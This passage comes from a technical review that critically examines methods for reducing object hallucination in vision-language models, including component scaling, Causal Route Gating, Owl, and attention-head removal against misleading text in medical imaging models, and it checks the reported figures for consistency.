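As a control, the researchers scaled the same number of randomly chosen components in three models. The hallucination rate rose by 1.1 points in Qwen3-VL, 7.2 in Llama-3.2 and 0.7 in InternVL3-8B, so the choice of components matters. But a random set will usually include some grounding components, and the researchers did not match the sets by layer, so this is a weaker control than the layer-matched one Yasser and colleagues used for CLIP.

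A second control multiplied the outputs of the grounding components by 0. Accuracy fell to 50 or 51% in every model, which Liu, Zhong and colleagues take as evidence that the two pathways have different functions. However, this comparison removes one pathway completely and only partly suppresses the other. Halving the grounding components hardly changed accuracy in any model. On the 100 selection questions, it lowered InternVL3-14B's hallucination rate from 20% to 8% and raised its accuracy from 87% to 89%. This is at least as good as halving the hallucination components, although the result is based on only about six answers.

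The researchers also compared scaling with steering, which changes activations along a chosen direction instead of shrinking the whole output. One steering method removed the direction that separates the average activation on hallucinated answers from the average on correct ones. It did not lower the hallucination rate in any of the three models tested. The other trained a small classifier on each attention head to distinguish the two kinds of answer, then shifted the activations of the most informative heads along the classifiers' directions. This reduced hallucination by 4.1 points on average, compared with 7.4 for scaling, though in InternVL3-8B it reduced hallucination slightly more than scaling did (11.0 points compared with 10.0).

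This may be because hallucinated and correct answers differ along more than one direction. In the hallucination components, the strongest direction accounted for only 45 to 69% of the variation. Scaling down a component affects all directions, but this means it also weakens useful information. In an attention layer, it weakens information from both the image and the text.

### Is co-occurrence the cause?

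Noise removes all visual information, so this trace cannot isolate the cue that a table gives for chairs, as a trace with matched pairs could. Every absent object in the adversarial split tends to appear with something in the photograph, so co-occurrence is present in both groups of answers. The model's errors may instead come from small or similar-looking objects, or from wrong labels. If Qwen3-VL correctly answered "yes" for the 2.2% of objects labeled absent that are actually present, those answers would make up about a quarter of its 8.4% hallucination rate. Patching between the original and repainted photographs from *Causal-HalBench* would be a more direct test.

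The other POPE splits give some evidence about the cue. If the suppressed components mainly carried co-occurrence, scaling them down should remove a larger share of the errors on adversarial questions than on random ones. In Llama-3.2, scaling them down removed 76% of the errors on the adversarial split, 74% on the popular one and 80% on the random one. In InternVL3-8B, the figures were 64%, 65% and 60%. The components in these two models therefore seem to affect false "yes" answers in general.

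Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested the same settings on AMBER, a benchmark with separate questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to each other.

| Relative reduction in hallucination | Existence | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 36% | negligible |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 15% | 6% | none (rate rose 1.5 points) |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 42% | 47% | 23% |
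| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 39% | 17% |
| InternVL3-14B | negligible | none (rate rose 1.0 point) | 3% |

They conclude that the components also contribute to relational errors but not to attribute errors. Qwen3-VL fits this conclusion best. In Llama-3.2, attribute errors fell by 9.5 points and relational errors by 6.5, so relational errors fell more only in relative terms. Oddly, in three models, components selected with existence questions had less effect on AMBER's existence questions than on its relational ones. The correct answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly.

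### Do the models just say "no" more often?

The same concern applies to POPE, where the published figures allow a check. With equal numbers of present and absent objects,

$$\text{recall} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - (1 - \text{hallucination rate}).$$

If accuracy stays the same while the hallucination rate falls by 14 points, recall must also fall by 14 points. The table shows recall and the share of "yes" answers, both derived from the published results. Its last column gives *d′*, which measures how well a model separates present from absent objects. *d′* equals *z*(recall) − *z*(hallucination rate), where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. In the standard theory of such decisions, *d′* stays the same if a model only becomes more reluctant to answer "yes".

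| Before → after scaling | Recall | "Yes" answers | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% → 78.4% | 46.6% → 41.2% | 2.41 → 2.54 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 82.0% → 80.0% | 43.5% → 41.5% | 2.56 → 2.72 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 88.0% → 73.6% | 53.2% → 39.0% | 2.08 → 2.34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.4% → 78.4% | 54.0% → 42.0% | 2.44 → 2.38 |
| InternVL3-14B | 91.5% → 84.5% | 53.5% → 46.8% | 2.39 → 2.36 |

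In every model, recall fell by at least as many points as the hallucination rate. Llama-3.2 wrongly reported 14 fewer of every hundred absent objects but missed 14 more of every hundred present ones. *d′* rose slightly in three models and fell slightly in two, but each value has a standard error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, so these changes could easily be due to chance. Most of the reported reduction in hallucination would be expected if the models had just become more reluctant to say "yes".

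Liu, Zhong and colleagues recognised this problem in their steering experiments, where they rejected a setting that sharply reduced recall in InternVL3-8B. They did not apply the same check to scaling. A direct control would be to subtract a constant from the score for "yes" until the model hallucinates as rarely as it does after scaling, and then compare recall under the two methods.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, compared visual contrastive decoding, which shifts answers toward "yes", with a control that instructed the model to answer "yes" if possible. The control gave similar gains. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, contrastive decoding raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% on the random MSCOCO split, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about another image collection, where the model already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell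 from 80.9% to 78.0%.

In captioning, mentioning less is the equivalent of answering "no". In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) selected 32 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads, partly by removing heads and measuring how the probability of hallucinated words changed. They then trained only those heads to prefer human captions to the model's own hallucinated ones. On 200 test images, 10% of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 40% after the same training on random heads from the same layers. This comparison supports the choice of components more strongly than the random control in the five-model study did.

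In their main test, on 400 images, they also penalised object words whenever the selected heads paid little attention to the image. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 37% to 23%. But the captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and they mentioned 70% of the objects in the image, down from 78%. The human captions used in training were short, which probably explains part of this. When both models were limited to 64 tokens, the gap in hallucination rates narrowed, with 28.0% for the original and 21.5% for the edited model. The edited model's captions were still only 28 words long, compared with 50 for the original.

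## Separating image and text contributions within each attention head

Scaling down whole components, as in the five-model study of object hallucination, weakens useful information along with the language prior. An attention head's output is the sum of contributions from image tokens and text tokens, so scaling it down shrinks both.

Two methods therefore treat image and text contributions separately. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits each head's output and lowers only the part that comes from text. Owl, from *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changes how much the model attends to the image and to the text.

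### Why attention to the image is a poor measure

Attention weights seem to offer an easy way to find out how much a head relies on the image. One adds up the weights on the image tokens,

$$R = \sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j,$$

and calls a head visual if *R* is large. But *R* leaves out the value vectors *v_j*, which determine what the head passes on. To a first approximation, the image tokens change the score of an answer by

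$$\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j \langle G, v_j \rangle,$$

where *G* is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. If two image tokens each receive half of a head's attention, *R* is 1. If ⟨*G*, *v_j*⟩ is +2 for one token and −2 for the other, though, they cancel and the image has no effect on the answer.

Cheng and colleagues add that *R* rises when the words receive less attention, even if the match between the query and the image tokens stays the same. This objection is weaker, because the image tokens' weights also grow in that case, so the head passes on more of their values.

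On POPE's popular split, the rank correlation between *R* and the size of the image tokens' effect was 0.58, so attention partly predicts how large the effect is. It barely predicts the direction, which was negative in 50.3% of all cases and in 51.5% of cases in the top tenth by attention share. Cheng and colleagues present the negative effects as evidence of harmful visual content, but many of them are probably helpful, because the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" and the correct answer to half the questions is "no".

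Some image tokens receive a great deal of attention regardless of the question. *See What You Are Told* (2025) calls them visual attention sinks and reports that preventing text tokens from attending to them had little effect on performance. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that, in four models with strong sinks, these tokens held 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

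The researchers then edited the sinks' keys so they no longer attracted attention. The freed attention went to a text token that also acts as a sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points. When they redirected it to the rest of the image, attention to the object in question increased up to 2.6-fold, but accuracy stayed the same. In Gemma-4, however, the image sinks have values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the model's output.

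Attention share can also miss important heads. Lietzow and colleagues examined how the heads they identified as important switch between an object's colour in the picture and its usual colour. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, these heads shift attention between image and text. In PaliGemma, they switch through differences in the content they read, which *R* does not measure.

### An exact split and two gates

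Cheng and colleagues' method, Causal Route Gating, uses the fact that a head's output at any position is a weighted sum of value vectors. Every position the head reads holds either an image token or a text token, so the sum falls into two parts with no remainder:

$$O = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} \alpha_j v_j}_{O_{\text{img}}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} \alpha_j v_j}_{O_{\text{txt}}}.$$

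Multiplying by the output matrix *W_O* preserves the split, because (*O*_img + *O*_txt)*W_O* = *O*_img*W_O* + *O*_txt*W_O*. Each part can then have its own factor, or gate:

$$\tilde{O} = g_{\text{img}}\, O_{\text{img}} + g_{\text{txt}}\, O_{\text{txt}}.$$

With both gates at 1, the head works normally. The attention weights come from one softmax over all tokens and stay fixed, so closing the text gate doesn't increase the head's attention to the image. Blocking the text before the softmax would increase it, since the remaining weights would still sum to one.

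Let *ℓ*(*g*_img, *g*_txt) be the model's decision score when one head has these gates and all other heads are unchanged. The effect of each part is the change in score when it is switched off:

$$\Delta_{\text{img}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta_{\text{txt}} = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0).$$

For yes/no questions, *ℓ* is the yes-minus-no score above. For captions, it is the log-probability of the word that the model is about to write. A positive effect means that the part raises the score. The visual reliance index compares the sizes of the two effects:

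$$\mathrm{VRI} = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{img}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{img}}| + |\Delta_{\text{txt}}|}.$$

The published formula adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. Switching off part of the model, like patching with a noised image, cannot isolate a single spurious cue.

Suppose the model wrongly says that there is a chair beside a bare table. The scores for one head are invented:

| Image part | Text part | Yes minus no |
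|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.8 |
| off | on | 1.1 |
| on | off | 0.2 |

The image part's effect is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the text part's effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. The index is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. The text part pushes the model towards "yes" while the image part pushes it away, so the method would lower this head's text gate and leave its image gate at 1.

If the text gate drops to 0.25 and the score changes in proportion, the score falls to 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.35. Multiplying the whole head by 0.25 would lower it only to 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.575, because that would also weaken the evidence for "no". The answer is still "yes" either way, so the method changes several heads at once.

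It acts only on heads whose two parts have effects with opposite signs:

| | Image part raises the score | Image part lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Text part raises the score | no change | text gate between 0 and 0.5 |
| Text part lowers the score | text gate between 0.5 and 1 | no change |

The method selects the heads with the lowest visual reliance index from each of the two conflict groups, usually around ten per group, and lowers the text gate most for those with the lowest values. This rule can favour heads with hardly any conflict. A head with an image effect of −0.01 and a text effect of +0.6 has an index of 0.016, so it would lose more of its text part than the head in the example, even though its image part barely opposes the answer.

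### Estimating the effects with one gradient

Measuring the effects exactly takes two extra runs per head, or about 2,000 for every word in a model with 1,024 heads. Cheng and colleagues estimate them from a single gradient *G*, computed with all gates at 1:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{img}} = \langle G, O_{\text{img}} \rangle, \qquad \hat{\Delta}_{\text{txt}} = \langle G, O_{\text{txt}} \rangle.$$

Each estimate takes the slope of the score at a gate value of 1 and extends it in a straight line to a gate value of 0. If the text gate's slope in the example is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 instead of the true 0.6.

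To check the approximation, they computed exact effects for 32 heads on each of 50 POPE questions. Half were the heads with the lowest visual reliance index, and the other half were chosen at random.

| | Correlation, all heads | Correlation, random heads | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image part | 0.90 | 0.78 | 93.1% |
| Text part | 0.86 | 0.70 | 90.4% |

Both signs were right in 86.7% of cases, so about 13% of the heads would end up in the wrong cell of the table above. The test covers one head at a time, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that lowering several gates together can produce interactions that the estimates leave out.

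### Results of Causal Route Gating

The five benchmarks are POPE, MME, AMBER, CHAIR and MMHal-Bench. CHAIR compares captions with the objects annotated in each photograph, and MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4 to judge answers to 96 open-ended questions.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen-VL-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, average accuracy | 81.4% → 87.7% | 83.1% → 87.3% |
| CHAIR, captions with an absent object | 52.8% → 34.2% | 50.2% → 32.4% |
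| CHAIR, present objects mentioned | 77.3% → 77.8% | 76.4% → 81.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with hallucinations | 65.3% → 50.9% | 58.2% → 48.8% |
| MME, total score | 1,640 → 1,897 | no total given |
| AMBER, captions with hallucinations | 36.7% → 23.2% | not tested |

The caption results are the most convincing because the captions became slightly longer and mentioned at least as many of the objects present, so the models did not avoid errors by saying less. Accuracy on POPE also rose by 4.8 to 6.6 points in three larger models with 13 to 34 billion parameters.

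Generating a token takes 139.2 milliseconds instead of 61.3, or 2.27 times as long, and uses almost no extra memory. Most of the added time goes into a second forward pass with the new gates.

There are several reasons to doubt the POPE results. Cheng and colleagues tuned the number of heads separately for each benchmark. They also compared layer ranges on POPE's popular split, and the best accuracy from that comparison, 88.4% for LLaVA, is their main result for the split. Some of the published accuracy and F1 figures are also incompatible with each other. When a test has equal numbers of present and absent objects, F1 cannot be lower than 2 − 1/accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy of 91.45% on the random split therefore requires an F1 of at least 90.6%, but the paper reports 89.23%. Two of the method's other eight POPE results have the same problem.

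The ablations are also puzzling, because one reported accuracy is higher than the method should be able to reach. LLaVA's average accuracy was 87.5% when the method changed only heads whose image part favours "no", and 87.3% when it changed only heads whose image part favours "yes". By the method's logic, the first variant can only push answers towards "no", so it can remove false "yes" answers but can't make the model recognise more objects. The unchanged model's accuracy and F1 imply that it recognised 72.8% of the objects that were present. Even with no false "yes" answers, its accuracy would be (72.8 + 100)/2 = 86.4%, below the reported 87.5%.

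Interactions between gates might explain this, but so might a baseline run under less favourable conditions. Yin, Si and Wang measured 87.1% for the unchanged LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random split, while this paper reports 83.3%. The paper also doesn't compare text gating with scaling down the same heads as a whole, or with reducing the text contribution of randomly chosen heads. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from separating the image and text contributions.

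### Owl: reweighting attention and contrasting two runs

Owl uses attention weights rather than effects on the answer. For each layer, Yu and colleagues divide the average attention to an image token by the average attention to a text token:

$$V = \frac{\text{average weight on an image token}}{\text{average weight on a text token}}.$$

Both averages cover all the heads in the layer, and the text includes the question and the words generated so far. In LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated words tended to have a lower ratio than other words.

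Owl's ratio has the weaknesses of attention share and also depends on the length of the text. Suppose 500 image tokens receive 40% of the attention, an average of 0.0008 each, and the text receives the other 60%. With 50 text tokens, the ratio is 0.0008/0.012, or 0.07. With 150, it is 0.0008/0.004, or 0.2, although the division of attention between image and text hasn't changed. Text sinks also distort the ratio. In seven of the models that Zhang, Martin and colleagues tested, one text token received 40 to 65% of the question's attention. Such a token passes on very little, but its attention counts in full in the ratio's denominator.

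Owl compares the ratio at each word with a threshold *V_b* for the layer, the 80th percentile among hallucinated words in 2,000 samples. A ratio below the threshold should make the intervention stronger. The published rule adds the following amount to two base strengths, α for the image and β for the text:

$$\min\!\left(T\,\frac{V - V_b}{V_b},\; T\right), \qquad T = 0.2.$$

But *V* − *V_b* is negative whenever the rule applies, so the formula as printed weakens the intervention. With LLaVA's base strength of α = 0.4 and a ratio at half the threshold, the formula gives a strength of 0.3. The paper's description implies the opposite sign, which would give 0.5.

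The model then runs in two ways. If *A* is the original attention value, the two runs change it as follows:

| | Attention to image tokens | Attention to text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-favoured run | *A* + α\|*A*\| | *A* − β\|*A*\| |
| Text-favoured run | *A* − α\|*A*\| | *A* + β\|*A*\| |

Owl scores each candidate word by

$$(1+\lambda)\log p_{\text{vision}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{text}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

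This resembles visual contrastive decoding, except that the second run reduces attention to the real image instead of using a noised one. In an invented example, the caption so far is "a man holding a", and the picture shows a racket but no ball.

| | Racket | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, vision-favoured run | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Log-probability, text-favoured run | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Combined score | −0.88 | −1.00 |

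"Ball" is still slightly ahead in the vision-favoured run. It loses after the subtraction because the text-favoured run makes it much more likely.

In Yu and colleagues' causal diagram, attention mediates the effect of the inputs on the output, and the visual and language priors affect the output only through attention. This assumption is doubtful, because a language prior can also come from the value vectors or the feed-forward blocks. Owl would then leave that source of the prior in place, although the contrast might still reduce its influence on the answer.

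The table compares Owl with greedy decoding, in which the unchanged model always picks its most likely word.

| | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an absent object | 47.4% → 26.2% | 34.2% → 21.2% | 51.9% → 29.3% |
| Mentioned objects that are absent | 16.4% → 8.1% | 8.8% → 6.2% | 16.9% → 9.7% |
| Average caption length | 108.7 → 98.4 | 79.5 → 73.6 | 118.9 → 108.2 |
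| POPE score, random | 83.6 → 90.2 | 64.6 → 82.2 | 81.9 → 85.2 |
| POPE score, popular | 84.2 → 88.1 | 63.3 → 78.4 | 78.1 → 82.3 |
| POPE score, adversarial | 80.2 → 90.5 | 62.2 → 79.0 | 80.2 → 83.4 |

These figures are the best of 20 runs, so they are probably optimistic. The captions also became 7 to 10% shorter, which may account for a small part of the reduction in hallucinations. However, GPT-4V rated LLaVA's captions more detailed than before (5.9 compared with 5.3).

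Effects on other tasks varied. LLaVA's score rose from 48.8 to 52.5 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, but fell from 70.0 to 66.5 on ScienceQA. MiniGPT-4's score for reading text in images fell from 47.0 to 35.0.

### What the two methods measure and change

| | Causal Route Gating | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | estimated effect of each part on the current decision | ratio of attention to image and text tokens |
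| Level | single head | whole layer |
| Signal for intervention | the two parts have opposite effects | the ratio is below a threshold |
| Change | text part of selected heads | attention to image and text in every head of a layer |
| Runs per word | two, plus one gradient | two |

Causal Route Gating's measurement is better than Owl's because it accounts for what a head passes on and whether this raises or lowers the score. Owl doesn't distinguish attention to the image that supports an answer from attention that counts against it. It also increases attention in proportion to its current value, so image sinks receive the largest increases.

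The published scores aren't enough to tell which method works better. Both papers test PAI, an earlier method that increases attention to the image, with LLaVA-1.5 on POPE's adversarial split. PAI scores 90.3 in the Owl paper and 83.2 in Cheng and colleagues' paper. That difference is larger than the gap either paper reports between PAI and its own method on that split.

### Text positions also hold image information

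Both methods classify information by its position in the sequence, so they count everything at a text token as text. This would be accurate only if text tokens did not yet contain information from the image. In LLaVA, they start to receive it in the first layers.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how information flows between image and text by blocking attention between groups of tokens, mainly in LLaVA-1.5-13B. They blocked it across a window of nine layers at a time and measured the probability of the correct answer. Blocking attention from the question to the image around layers 0 to 4 lowered that probability by about 60% on average. A second drop near layer 10 averaged about 21% in four of the six tasks. Blocking direct attention from the last position to the image made almost no difference in most tasks,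 while blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% in one task. The other three LLaVA models, including the 7B version, showed a similar pattern.

On POPE's popular split, Causal Route Gating changes layers 8 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. By those layers, the representation of the word "chair" in the question may already contain evidence from the image that a chair is present. If a head attends to that word and pushes the answer towards "yes", the effect counts as text in the visual reliance index, and lowering the text gate could remove the visual evidence that the method is meant to protect. The image part covers only what the head takes directly from image tokens, and this direct route is often the less important one in these models.

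The size of the problem probably depends on the task. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that removing image tokens after early layers has little effect on single-token predictions, whereas captioning requires them through deeper layers. Reading the image directly may therefore matter more in captioning, although the words generated so far can also contain visual information.

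Neither paper addresses this limit. Cheng and colleagues discuss a different one, in which the image part is itself biased. If a model represents a pink banana as yellow, both parts favour the wrong colour, so there is no conflict for the method to act on. One could estimate how much of a text part is visual by recomputing it with the question's words blocked from attending to the image in all earlier layers, then measuring how much it changes.

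## Medical models: when a sentence overrides the image

In *CRAFT*, Zhu and colleagues introduce the failure with a chest radiograph that shows clear signs of pneumonia. The text beside it says that the patient reported no cough, and the model answers "non-pneumonia". A missing cough is only weak evidence against pneumonia, but the model wrongly lets it outweigh what the image shows. They trace this failure to a handful of attention heads.

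Such reversals are common. *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark of chest X-rays with misleading context, starts from decisions that models got right from the image alone. Adding a misleading preliminary note reversed 78.1% of them. Misleading reports of earlier examinations reversed 60.9%, and misleading reasons for the examination 45.6%. Even excluding cases with preliminary notes, 65.3% of the decisions reversed by text switched to the answer the text implied, compared with 17.6% for misleading visual context. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in open and proprietary models. Pairing a radiograph with the history of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis hurt performance far more than keeping the history and swapping the radiograph.

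### Creating the two failures

Zhu and colleagues study this failure and a second one, in which the model gives a definite answer even though the image is too degraded to support it. They tested three sizes of the medical model Hulu-Med and two general models, InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The questions came from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two collections of questions about medical images. The tests with degraded images also used questions from HealMed-VQA.

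They produced the first failure by adding a sentence that presents the wrong answer as evidence, placed at the start of the prompt, before the question or just before the answer. This sentence is more direct than "no cough reported" because it states the wrong answer outright. They produced the second failure by blacking out the part of the image needed for the diagnosis and telling the model that it could answer "unknown".

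The paper reports keeping only questions that the model answered correctly without the misleading sentence and wrongly with it. If so, the unchanged model would follow the sentence every time. But its reported rates range from 7% to 98%, so the selection must have been looser, at least for some positions of the sentence.

### From layers to heads

The localisation starts from the preference margin,

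$$\delta = \log p(\text{wrong answer}) - \log p(\text{right answer}),$$

which is positive when the model favours the wrong answer. For the clean run, the researchers use the same image and question with text that doesn't contradict the image. They then patch one layer's state at a time from this run into the run with the misleading sentence. A layer's score is the amount by which this brings the margin closer to its clean value:

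$$S(l) = |\delta_{\text{conflict}} - \delta_{\text{clean}}| - |\delta_{\text{patched}}(l) - \delta_{\text{clean}}|.$$

Suppose the margin is −2.0 in the clean run, +1.0 with the sentence and −1.5 after patching. The sentence shifts the margin by 3.0, and 0.5 of that shift remains after patching, so the score is 2.5 out of a possible 3.0. The last layer should always reach the maximum because its state determines the answer, so the useful information is how early the score rises. The score rose in layers 12 to 17 of Hulu-Med-4B and layers 14 to 20 of InternVL3.5-4B, which both have 36 layers.

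The clean and misleading prompts can differ in length, so Zhu and colleagues replace the states of only eight tokens around the answer position. They chose eight because the curve for eight tokens agreed best with the median of the curves for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 tokens. But eight is the middle size, so if the curve changes steadily with the number of tokens, the curve for eight will be closest to the median whether or not it gives the most accurate trace.

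Next, they remove heads one at a time within the chosen layers. They select a head if removing it lowers the margin on misleading prompts by more than a set threshold and lowers accuracy on clean prompts by less than a second threshold. They select 6 of the 1,152 heads in Hulu-Med-4B (0.5%) and 10 in InternVL3.5-4B (0.9%).

For degraded images, they multiply the outputs of all heads in a layer by 0.2 and measure how much the probability of "unknown" rises. They then test individual heads in the layers with the largest rise, which are layers 31 to 35 in Hulu-Med-4B and 25 to 35 in InternVL3.5-4B. From these, they select five to seven heads per model.

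The two sets of heads did not overlap, which the paper presents as evidence that the failures have separate mechanisms. The difference in depth is better evidence, because two sets this small drawn at random from the 1,152 heads would also have no overlap about 95% of the time.

### What removing the heads changed

The table gives the share of VQA-RAD questions on which the model followed the misleading sentence. Each cell lists this share for the unchanged model, then for the model with random heads removed, and then for the model with the same number of selected heads removed.

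| | Sentence before the question | Sentence just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-4B | 44.6 / 40.8 / 14.4% | 98.2 / 98.7 / 70.3% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 36.5 / 35.2 / 14.7% | 88.0 / 88.3 / 67.5% |
| Hulu-Med-14B | 10.6 / 10.4 / 6.9% | 24.2 / 24.9 / 16.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 21.7 / 24.0 / 7.4% | 60.6 / 77.7 / 19.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.2 / 17.0 / 7.5% | 58.0 / 58.2 / 34.0% |

The largest drops were 41 points, in InternVL3.5-4B on VQA-RAD and in Hulu-Med-4B on SLAKE. Removing random heads had little effect or made the problem worse. Most of the reduction seems to come from a few heads. In a separate test of different thresholds on Hulu-Med-4B, removing two heads lowered the rate from 44.6% to 24.6%. Removing 31 lowered it to 22.1%, but also made the model follow the sentence on another 7.9% of questions where it had previously not done so.

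On yes/no questions with a misleading sentence, Hulu-Med-4B's accuracy rose from 63.4% to 88.4% when the right answer was "yes" and from 46.8% to 94.4% when it was "no". Answering "no" more often can't explain both gains, though it could explain much of the apparent improvement in the study of object hallucination.

Removing heads found on one dataset also helped on another. Removing those found on SLAKE made Hulu-Med-4B follow misleading sentences on VQA-RAD 30.8 points less often. For InternVL3.5-4B, the same test gave a reduction of 13.7 points, but removing heads found on VQA-RAD gave a reduction of only 1.1 points on SLAKE.

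Removing heads from Hulu-Med-4B at the positions found in InternVL3.5-4B reduced the rate by 18.0 points on VQA-RAD. There is no reason to expect heads at the same position in two networks to have the same function unless the networks descend from the same language model. These two probably do, since they have identical dimensions, so the result is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than it would be for unrelated networks.

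The second intervention raised the share of "unknown" answers on masked images:

| | Unchanged | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE, Hulu-Med-4B | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
| SLAKE, InternVL3.5-4B | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| SLAKE, Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| HealMed-VQA, Hulu-Med-4B | 78.4% | 86.8% | 98.2% |
| HealMed-VQA, InternVL3.5-4B | 81.6% | 82.5% | 93.6% |
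| HealMed-VQA, Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.7% | 87.5% | 95.1% |

The 75% rise mentioned in the paper's introduction must be relative, since the largest rise in the table is 27 points. InternVL3.5-4B's percentages on SLAKE are consistent with a test set of 31 images. If so, the model abstained on ten images instead of seven, which could easily be due to chance. In Hulu-Med-4B, removing random heads produced 28% of the rise on SLAKE and 42% of the rise on HealMed-VQA. The selected heads transferred poorly between models. On SLAKE, using the head positions selected in InternVL3.5-4B made Hulu-Med-4B abstain slightly less often.

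### The cost on clean inputs

Zhu and colleagues report that removing the heads left clean accuracy "virtually unchanged", and support this with a measure called "correct to wrong", which never exceeded 5.1% for the selected heads. However, this measure counts only questions on which the model followed a misleading sentence after the edit but not before, so it doesn't show how the edit affects questions without such a sentence.

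An appendix reports how removing heads affects accuracy on clean inputs. Accuracy starts at 100% because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly. Removing the heads behind the first failure lowered it by 2.2 to 3.6 points in three models, and removing those behind the second lowered it by 6.8 to 11.1 points. The table shows both results for Hulu-Med-4B alongside those of two methods that retrain the model.

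| Hulu-Med-4B | Follows misleading sentence | Clean accuracy, VQA-RAD | "Unknown" on masked images | Clean accuracy, SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.6% | 100% | 37.9% | 100% |
| Random heads removed | 40.8% | 96.7% | 45.5% | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuned on conflict examples | 22.3% | 97.2% | 54.6% | 97.0% |
| Trained on preferred and rejected answers | 19.5% | 97.4% | 57.6% | 96.2% |
| Selected heads removed | 14.4% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 90.7% |
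| Fine-tuned and selected heads removed | 10.8% | 96.9% | 69.7% | 92.4% |

For misleading text, the loss of accuracy is modest compared with the benefit. For masked images the loss is much larger, and preference training achieves nearly three quarters of the gain in abstention with less than half the loss of accuracy. The lost answers may be cases where the edited model now outputs "unknown" for a clear image. A model can abstain more often on masked images just by abstaining more often in general, so one would need the rate of "unknown" on clean images to tell whether the edited model is better at distinguishing masked images from clean ones.

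It is also unclear whether removing the selected heads does less harm than removing random ones. In the comparison above, SLAKE accuracy was 96.9% after removing random heads and 90.7% after removing the selected heads. In another comparison in the same appendix, accuracy after removing random heads was 88.4%.

These figures also would not show whether a model had stopped using helpful clinical text. Every added sentence in the main test is false, so a model that ignored all clinical text would get a perfect score. In practice, a patient's history usually helps. The researchers also wrote sentences that support the right answer, but they used them on questions the model could already answer, where they could not improve the score. A fairer test would use true sentences with questions that the model gets wrong from the image alone.

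### What the latent confounder can be

The paper justifies its patching with a structural causal model. Each layer's state *h_l* depends on the previous layer, the image *X_v*, the text *X_t*, the weights Θ and a latent confounder *U*:

$$h_l = f_l(h_{l-1}, X_v, X_t, \Theta, U).$$

*U* includes coupling between image and text, along with the overlapping words and visual ambiguity that can make a head's activity misleading. The paper offers a proof that replacing a head's output with its clean value blocks the path from the head through *U* to the answer.

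*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a deterministic causal model whose only outside variable is the input. The same image, text and weights always produce the same activations. Overlapping words are a property of the text, ambiguity is a property of the image, and the coupling of image and text is part of what the weights compute. In a trained network, *U* can therefore only stand for input features that vary from one question to the next, which makes it a confounder in the researcher's analysis rather than a common cause in the training data.

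The clean-state swap deals with that problem without any assumption about *U*, because each question serves as its own control and only the replaced state differs. But an ambiguous image still influences both runs, and the patch may have a larger effect on such images, in which case the average effect depends on which questions are in the sample. When the model could answer only half of the sample correctly without the sentence, the selected heads overlapped with the main set by only 10 to 25%.

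The proof describes the result as a controlled direct effect, which normally means the effect that remains when intermediate variables are held fixed. Here every later layer recomputes after the swap, so the swap measures the head's effect through all paths.

The final selection of heads uses removal rather than the clean-state swap. The paper treats the two as equivalent because both set the head's output to a value that doesn't depend on *U*. The invented example below shows why they differ. The right answer is "yes", the sentence says "no", and the table gives each head's contribution to the margin in favour of "no".

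| | Clean prompt | Misleading sentence | Change from swap | Change from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, repeats the sentence's claim | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Head B, always leans towards "no" | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

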